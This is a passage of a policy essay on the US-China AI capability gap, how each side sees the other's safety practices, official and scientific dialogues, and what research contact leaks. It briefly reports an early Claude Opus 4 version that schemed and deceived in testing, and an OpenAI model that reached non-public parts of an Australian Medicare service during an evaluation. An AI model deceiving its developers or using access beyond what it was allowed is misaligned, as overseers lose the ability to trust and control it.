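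| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

On the maths test the models are nearly equal, partly because no model can score above 100%. V4 did much worse on tests that weren't public, perhaps because companies can't prepare for those. CAISI had also chosen its list of tests before it saw the results. A different list would still have given a different number of months, but an American who relied on DeepSeek's report would have been badly misled, even if they had many friends in China.

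Careful testing of Chinese models depends on their developers publishing the weights. CAISI could run V4 on machines it rented because DeepSeek had published the weights. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 11 days before publishing its weights, officials could run only a selection of tests on the company's service.

K3 came as a second shock. One day after its release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The model surprised Silicon Valley and ranked third in the world on one index, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best models American companies offered, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). On the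 day of the release, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how well K3 did real work.

Within a week of K3's release, British and American officials had published their own results on one dangerous skill, hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The best models did so in 20 attempts on average.

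Official test results gave evidence against the most alarming reading of K3 after seven days, sooner than anyone could have arranged a visit or a conference. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas someone who knew Moonshot's engineers might have heard in the spring that a much larger model was coming, if the engineers had been free to say so.

Americans also learn about Chinese models by using them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House select committee on China, found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models. The investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Engineers at such companies try models on real work and probably know their strengths and weaknesses better than many analysts do.

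This knowledge may not reach the people who make policy. The committee found much of the use hard to track, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. Some Americans may use a Chinese model every day without knowing it.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese companies will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap is a forecast and usually less certain. The two gaps differ whenever one side is progressing faster than the other.

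The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that China was 3 to 12 months behind the US in AI in a 2026 report that appeared in Chinese on Huxiu (虎嗅网). Epoch AI also compares open-weight with closed models, which is roughly a comparison of the two countries because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
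| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CNAS | Chinese and American AI in general, 2026 | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
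| scaling01 | The same models on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Epoch's range of 4 to 14 months shows how the gap has varied over time. It isn't a margin of error, so it can't replace the invented standard errors in the example above.

The two figures from scaling01 concern the same model in the same week. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives a lot of weight to agentic tasks and short coding tasks, at which K3 was good. Epoch's index is broader and includes hard mathematics, at which K3 was weaker. If past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on Epoch's. More contact with Chinese researchers couldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

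The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3% and calls it the lowest on record. A 3% gap may be compatible with an eight-month gap. In CAISI's results, V4 was 3% behind GPT-5.5 on competition maths and 44% behind on PortBench.

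The estimates also go out of date quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and came fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) cited a forecast that the model's open release would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The most likely reason is that American companies had released stronger models in November. The EconoTimes article also puts K3.1 Pro about three months behind a closed American model on a different index.

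Some expect the gap to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months and cites American export controls and a crackdown on copying American models through their outputs. As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably three to nine months behind overall, and closer at some kinds of coding.

### What tests leave out

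All these estimates use released models, and American companies have sometimes held their best ones back. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap in spring 2026 at under two months for released models, but at about six months if one counted Mythos from the date Anthropic first had it.

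A model's score is also a poor guide to how many copies of it a country can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many advanced chips, that country can use far more copies for research or cyberattacks. Satellite images and company accounts give some idea of American and Chinese computing power. Conversations can help too. For example, Chinese companies told the American investor David Cheng how short of computing power they were, although hosts have reasons to exaggerate or play down shortages.

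Plans are even harder to judge. The House committee concluded, partly from Chinese documents, that Beijing wants other countries to depend on its models. China's State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy had written about combining cheap exports with products that are hard to switch away from. Dependence may well be the government's aim, but the documents don't show whether Moonshot's engineers share it, or whether they release weights mainly because it wins them users and recruits. An American who knew those engineers well could make a better guess.

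Testing may also become harder. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committee. If it does, American officials will have much less to test, so they will need personal contacts, which take years to build.

### Who can see more?

China has an advantage in language. Many more Chinese researchers can read English than American researchers can read Chinese, because far more Chinese students go to the United States than American students go to China. For example, a Chinese magazine translated the CNAS report, a hawkish American study of Chinese AI, for a general audience, and advised readers to treat it critically and use it to understand how Americans think. No survey compares how much each side reads about the other. Translation software has made Chinese sources much easier to use, but an American still has to know that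 an article exists and think it worth reading.

American researchers have better access to Chinese models than Chinese researchers have to American ones. Anyone with powerful enough computers can download the weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page and study them for months. As Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, nobody outside Moonshot could check its claims until it published the weights. That remains true of the leading American models, whose weights are never published. Chinese researchers can send those models questions, often by getting round the companies' restrictions on users in China, but they can't examine the weights.

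So Chinese researchers probably know more about American people and debates, and Americans know more about Chinese models. That suggests China is more likely than the US to misjudge how strong the other's best AI is, because the most advanced models are mostly American and mostly closed, and the newest are often unreleased.

Opinion in China seems to swing as much as it does in America. 佘 writes that in the two quiet months before K3.1 Pro, people began asking whether Chinese models were finished. By 佘's account, K3 had cut the gap from over a year to about four months, but many people felt that it had widened again and doubted that open models could catch up with closed ones. After just one release, 佘 declared that China was back. These views come from commentators, though, and what Chinese officials believed in those months is not public.

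### Secrecy and complacency

One objection is that companies would hide their best work even if every researcher could travel freely. According to a Fudan University commentary on the AI Index, developers now disclose less about their training data and model sizes, and their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40. Companies produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025. A professor at Stanford usually can't find out what OpenAI is training, so a professor from Fudan is unlikely to learn it at a conference.

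This is largely right. Restoring the exchanges of 2019 wouldn't bring back the openness that AI companies had then. Visitors might still learn less specific things, such as which problems a laboratory's staff find hard or whether they believe its publicity. That would help more with judging intentions than with estimating the gap in months.

Ignorance might also make governments calmer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that American secrecy might keep China from knowing that the United States was building human-level AI, and then China would have no reason to go to war over it. This is a guess, and it is risky to rely on because the calm would last only until China found out.

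American policymakers felt comfortable before K3 because of official and independent estimates that were reasonable when researchers made them, not because they lacked information. If officials heard an estimate of eight months and forgot both the margin of error and the speed of progress, more contact with China would not have corrected that mistake.

The reverse can happen too. The House committee declared in November 2026 that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. Its main example was a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that an American developer had tested in September. The model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But that gap is close to the six months the committee rejected, and it is longer than six months if counted from when Anthropic's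 staff first had Mythos. The estimate of the gap had been about right, but anyone could now download a model with those abilities, which would be alarming with almost any lag behind the most advanced models.

Accurate information can itself be a reason to race. In the invented example, an estimated lead of 7 months with a standard error of 9 left a 22% chance of being behind. If contact with Chinese researchers cut the error to 3 months but also lowered the estimate to 2, that chance would rise to 25%. After K3 appeared, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as being at a crossroads. That pressure came from a model that Americans could test themselves, and knowing its makers better would not have made it less capable.

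## Does less contact hide how each country handles AI safety?

Both countries now publish a good deal about how they test AI models for danger, much more than in 2019, when research contact was easier. But it is still hard to learn from a distance how a laboratory behaves when safety conflicts with its other goals, including whether it would delay a release, whom it tells after an incident, and who can stop a training run. Less contact probably makes this harder, though nobody has measured by how much, and most Americans couldn't answer these questions about American companies either.

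### What each side can read

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that for most of the previous five years, it had been unclear to Western researchers whether their Chinese colleagues worried about AI causing a catastrophe. It said a growing number of papers, public statements and government documents now suggested that they did. Much of this evidence was written, so Americans could read it even as contact was getting harder.

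Some of the most detailed Chinese documents come from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. In July 2025 they published a framework that sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards, and those in the red zone should have their development or release halted. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this scheme to recent models and found none in the red zone. Concordia tested for biological and chemical risks, and the paper couldn't rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for these. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder scenarios for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

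Chinese companies publish less about their own models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine had one by the day of release, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies made no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, though they may have tested them in private. The total also counts every release equally, though a missing report matters much more for a company's best model than for a minor one.

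At least one of the nine, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), has started to publish more. Three of its staff helped Concordia AI write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). In September, Concordia AI's English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered the staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model.

Concordia's survey of Chinese safety research, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models and identified 11 groups that wrote many of them. The monthly count rose to about 36 in June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Single months can be misleading, but a nearly fourfold rise in two years is too large to be a one-month fluctuation. Most of the research groups are at universities,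 though, so their papers offer little information about what DeepSeek or Alibaba does before releasing a model.

Much of what Americans read about Chinese AI safety therefore comes through one organisation, Concordia, which co-wrote both frameworks, ran some of the tests, counts the papers and explains the policies in English. It does publish unwelcome findings, such as its report in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. But it depends on good relations with the laboratories it describes, and a foreign reader who knows nobody else in the field has few ways to notice what it has missed.

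Chinese researchers have more to read about American companies, and it is in a language most of them know. The main documents are system cards, which a company releases with a new model to describe how it behaved in tests. Some include embarrassing details. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so often.

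American companies also publish general frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve developers worldwide that had published one by December 2025, and scores the frameworks against a list of criteria. The scores cover only what the frameworks say, so a company could score well and still ignore its own framework.

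Joint safety papers would be another way to learn about the other side, but no one has published a count for recent years. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, gives only percentages for American safety researchers' foreign co-authors, and its data stop at 2022 because the records for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. It is therefore unknown whether joint work on safety has declined less than joint work on AI in general.

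### What the documents leave out

A published framework can be weak evidence of how a laboratory will behave, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all laboratories would delay an important release for safety reasons. Of these, 90% publish a framework, but so do 60% of the others, because it looks good. Learning that a laboratory has published one then raises the chance that it would delay from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose a staff member mentions a past release that the safety team held back. If half of the laboratories that would delay have such a story and only 5% of the others do, hearing it raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

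Some delays are public. In July 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would hold back its open-weight model for more safety tests. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a worrying result caused that delay, or Z.AI's staged release, or whether the model also needed other work. People on the team would know, as well as when someone asked for a delay and didn't get it.

Incidents are even harder to follow. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. Australia is a close American ally, so poor relations between governments can't explain the delay. More contact between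 American and Chinese researchers wouldn't necessarily have revealed such an incident sooner.

China has published official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention the risks of frontier models only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The guidelines don't make clear whether a company that found its model running uncontrolled on someone else's network would report it, or to whom.

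A company may not write down who has the power to stop a training run. Concordia's newsletter reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. Whether the department's head could overrule the people in charge of the product depends on the head's standing in the company. An organisation chart won't show this, but a colleague who has worked there may know.

### What scientists still do together

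The best-known unofficial channel on safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists. Participants include Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua, and the Canada-based researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

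Each meeting produced a joint statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines, which would forbid AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power or deceive their creators. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* explains that after the Venice meeting they proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross such lines. These statements are good evidence that some eminent scientists in China share these fears with colleagues abroad, but they contain little about what any laboratory is doing.

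The International AI Safety Report is more a shared reading of the evidence than a meeting. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The experts had full control over the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia as a contributor. Writing such a report lets people from both countries find out where they interpret the same study differently, but most of the material is already public.

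The Singapore Consensus came from a meeting in April 2025, timed to coincide with ICLR. WIRED reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did academics from Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on a list of research problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Rivals can agree on a list of unsolved problems fairly easily, since it doesn't commit them to anything or reveal their results.

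Some of this contact has moved to China. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai used to be almost entirely domestic, but more foreigners came in 2025. At the 2026 conference, Bengio spoke at Concordia's safety forum. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes first-hand observations by three experts who travelled there.

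No public report appears to name anyone who missed one of these safety meetings because they couldn't get Chinese exit approval or an American visa. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the organisers don't publish lists of people who declined, and someone who never got permission has little reason to announce it. Meeting in Shanghai avoids the exit rules for Chinese participants and may be one of the better ways to reach staff at companies like DeepSeek.

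### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments have talked about AI much less than their scientists have. They held their first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, then went two years without another formal discussion of AI risks.

| Date | Meeting | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | A first exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Agreement that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
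| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a new AI dialogue |
| September 2026 | Economic officials, then Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | According to the US, agreement that humans stay involved in major military decisions |

Concordia's *AI Safety in China* credits the technical meeting in Geneva with producing the nuclear agreement that the two presidents reached six months later. That is plausible, though they could have reached it without the meeting.

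At the earlier talks the two sides seem to have wanted different things. China treated the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department, which led the American side, saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American voice, and officials discussed the new channel during economic talks on 20 September, as Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported.

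The governments use different names for what they have set up, with China calling it an AI dialogue and the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. More seriously, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, a company's embarrassing accident might go unreported, or one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

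Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If government testers told each other how they test and how they respond to a bad result, each side would learn something that system cards leave out.

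The public results so far are vaguer. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent described an agreement covering "any military decisions" in one sentence and only "major" operations in the next. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention a military agreement, but reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to coordinate against its risks. Neither account describes a working session between people who test models. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

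### Which safety topics can rivals share?

Safety research isn't automatically harmless to share. Bucknall and colleagues asked four questions about any proposed cooperation:

1. Could it push forward the most dangerous abilities of AI everywhere?
2. Could it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
3. Could it expose other secrets, such as weak points in a power grid?
4. Could it give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

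They then applied these questions to four kinds of work.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | An inspector learns how a data centre protects itself | Easier to share |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country bends the standard to suit its own companies | Easier to share |
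| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to build something harmful | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | A testing method also makes the rival's model better | Harder to share |

A less obvious risk with evaluations is that a good way to test for danger can also be a good way to make a model more capable. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best possible performance out of it. One early method was to tell the model to think step by step. This raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in cooperating on tests for false or biased content, or on making test results more reliable in general.

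Verification carries risks too. A partner who helps design a monitoring device could hide a flaw in it and later cheat unnoticed. One suggested remedy is to develop such tools openly and pay people who find flaws.

Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgements by reasoning about each area rather than counting leaks, and they didn't try to measure the benefits. That matters because the safest topics may also reveal the least. When two countries write a protocol, they mostly write down what both already know. A shared definition of an incident would fix an obvious gap in the new alert channel, but it wouldn't show whether OpenAI or Alibaba reports its incidents. Verification methods could show what the other side really does, but most are at an early stage.

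### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Nuclear weapons offer a case in which contact between scientists did reveal what a rival was doing. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of an explosion from the seismic waves that reached distant instruments. But waves lose less of their strength under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, than under the American one in Nevada, so the same bomb looks bigger there. Seismologists have used these formulas for the two sites:

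Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(kilotons)

A legal test of 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to that magnitude would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. Official American estimates already corrected for part of the difference, but experts argued over how large the correction should be.

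In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place instruments near both countries' test sites. American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. Their data showed that the rock there carried seismic waves very well, which supported a larger correction and weakened the case that the Soviets had cheated. The Soviet government learned that it could let foreign monitors in without revealing the design of its weapons.

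When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. The two governments allowed more access in 1988, when each directly measured one of the other's tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a step towards arms control agreements.

Rock carries waves the same way whoever is watching, so the seismologists didn't have to trust their hosts' account of it. AI laboratories are much harder to check, because no instrument can measure a company's willingness to delay a release.

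### Weapons scientists in China

The contact between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories is a closer parallel because it concerned habits rather than physics. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began a formal exchange with Chinese institutes in the mid-1990s. The two sides worked on verifying a test ban, controlling exports, and guarding and counting nuclear material. In July 1998 they demonstrated equipment for the last of these tasks at an institute in Beijing.

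Americans saw how Chinese institutes kept track of their material and who was responsible for it, and Chinese specialists saw modern equipment and how Americans used it. Danny Stillman, a former head of intelligence at Los Alamos, also visited Chinese weapons facilities repeatedly during the decade and was impressed by their quality. His hosts had a reason to impress him, since nuclear weapons deter other countries only if those countries believe the weapons work.

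The exchange collapsed in 1999. A US House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads, and described scientific visits as one of the routes. Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist, and prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret data, but never with passing any of it to China. He spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the government's treatment of him.

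American intelligence agencies concluded in 1999 that China had obtained secret weapons information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. They couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from talks with foreign scientists, published work or its own research. So it isn't clear that the formal exchange itself leaked anything important. But ending it set back cooperation on guarding nuclear material, which recovered only slowly and mostly through civilian agencies. A joint training centre didn't open in Beijing until 2016. For years, Americans had far fewer chances to see whether Chinese nuclear material was secure, though both countries wanted it to be.

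### Do the people at the table know or decide anything?

Sceptics doubt that the AI dialogues reveal much about how each country handles AI safety. Most of the scientists who sign joint statements work at universities, while companies build the most capable models. Yao and Bengio may sincerely agree on a red line, but they do not decide what DeepSeek or OpenAI trains next and may not know what it will be. A Chinese participant who needs official approval to travel also has good reason to keep doubts about Chinese laboratories private.

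The sceptics gained more evidence in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and that Trump called efforts to restrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Three years of dialogues between eminent scientists hadn't persuaded either government to slow AI development.

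McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that Washington should keep official talks narrow and press harder with export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* sees divided bureaucracies as more of an obstacle. It says that unless some agency on each side can test models, set thresholds and order a response, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

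The sceptics are less convincing when they treat the scientists as outsiders, at least in China. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and spoke at the same Shanghai forum as Bengio. He also chairs a new Chinese group on AI safety standards, whose vice-chairs include people from a police research institute and the national computer emergency centre. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Anyone who talks to Zhou is talking to someone who helps write the rules, though he can't order a private company to stop a training run.

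The seismic project also depended on a scientist with access to his country's leader. The Soviet signatory, Evgeny Velikhov, advised Mikhail Gorbachev, and the project probably wouldn't have put American instruments in Kazakhstan without him. It isn't publicly known whether any scientist in the AI dialogues has that kind of access to Xi or Trump.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more modest case for official talks from former American officials, who said the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weak points. That could be true even if Beijing negotiates in bad faith. For example, an American tester who asks what happens after a model fails a test will learn something from the reply, especially if the Chinese officials disagree about who would decide what to do.

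## Does contact give away more than it teaches?

Limits on AI conferences and joint papers would probably prevent only a small part of the losses that worry each government. The biggest American complaint is that Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, which requires user accounts rather than scientific meetings. Limits are easier to justify for joint research with laboratories that serve China's military, but the strongest public examples of harm from such research come from fields other than AI.

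Supporters and opponents of contact both assume that researchers pass on things that papers leave out. If a Russian visitor could help physicists in Glasgow repeat a measurement after years of failure, an American professor could help a Chinese weapons laboratory in the same way.

### The American case for restriction

The House select committee on China made its case at length in September 2025. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse* counts about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. In more than 700 of them, the partners had ties to China's defence research and industry. (A later press release, *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships*, gives about 800, and puts the funding behind all the papers at more than $2.5 billion.)

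*From Ph.D. to PLA*, a report by the Select Committee on the CCP, accepts that international research has value but argues that the exchange with China is unfair. It says that Chinese institutions serve the state's military and economic goals, and that China has restricted foreign access to its largest database of academic papers while its own researchers read American work freely. The report also argues that the label "fundamental" makes research easier to exploit, because China's military looks for uses for even basic findings. It therefore rejects the usual defence that basic research is harmless because anyone can read the results.

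The committee's most striking evidence is a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor, who had also worked on Pentagon-funded research, helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. This is better evidence than a count of papers because it describes what the partnership led to. But an institution has reasons to exaggerate the value of its own partnerships, and this one concerned materials, not AI.

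The count is a poor measure of harm, since a paper on missile materials would add as much to the total as one on crop disease. But it shows that American researchers kept working with defence-linked institutions, many of them already on US government lists. The committee uses this to argue that universities can't police themselves.

In October 2026 it also released more than 700 pages of investigators' records from the National Science Foundation, along with a report described in the Select Committee on the CCP's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026). Some researchers in these cases hid Chinese jobs, pay or recruitment contracts. That is a real failure, because a funder can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about, but a hidden salary doesn't prove that anyone passed on a secret.

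### The Chinese case

China's government worries mainly about losing people. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 56% of NeurIPS 2019 authors with a first degree from China were studying or working at American institutions, and 37% at Chinese ones. In the government's view, China had educated these people and American companies and universities were getting the benefit.

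*Fox in the Henhouse* quotes a Chinese policy document that tells officials to encourage scholars who can't yet return to "serve the motherland" in other ways, such as part-time work and joint research. The committee sees this as a plan to acquire foreign technology. The text fits that reading, but it also fits one a Chinese official might give, that the policy is a way to recover part of what the country loses when its best students leave.

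As Chinese AI has improved, Chinese officials have also come to worry about losing know-how. An engineer who has trained a strong model with few advanced chips would be valuable to an American company, and the attempted sale of Manus to Meta showed that founders could take a whole team with them. Officials haven't published a count of illegal transfers, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

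### What would limits on contact prevent?

The answer depends on how the loss happens.

| Channel | What one side fears losing | Would limits on conferences or joint papers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Unwritten know-how, passed to a defence laboratory | Yes, though not for results that become public anyway |
| Trained people who return home | Years of skill and experience | Hardly, because they learn in degrees and jobs |
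| Recruitment | Founders and senior engineers | A little, because companies recruit at conferences |
| Theft | Code, designs and other secret files | Rarely, because thieves usually need inside access |
| Distillation | Some of a model's abilities | No, because it needs only access to the model |

Stopping a joint paper can stop the advice that co-authors give each other while they work, but the Chinese military can still read a similar paper by Americans alone. That advice matters most in fields that depend on hands-on skill, such as making new materials, and probably less in AI, where researchers can share their code.

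Joint work has reportedly been used for theft at least once. In 2006, a laboratory at Duke University built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that bent microwaves around an object. Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student there, encouraged a collaboration with a laboratory in China, and the Duke faculty agreed. *Fox in the Henhouse* reports that Liu allegedly passed on the group's unpublished work, and that by 2018 China was mass-producing related materials, probably for stealth fighters. A ban on the collaboration might have made the alleged theft harder, but Liu would still have had access to the Duke laboratory.

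In the best-known AI case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in 2024 with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in early 2026. Ding had access to the files through his job, not through joint research, so tighter controls inside Google would have done more to stop him than any rule about conferences.

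### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

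That project is one of many in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals because a team can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times. But a model trained on such answers doesn't gain all the abilities of the model that produced them, and its developer still needs advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

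On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a joint advisory, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared bulk-bought subscriptions among their developers and used proxy services to get round regional blocks. The agencies also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

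Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for others to build on. These problems are a reason not to rely on every item in the lists, but they don't disprove the main accusation, and the Chinese papers that Reuters found describe the practice openly.

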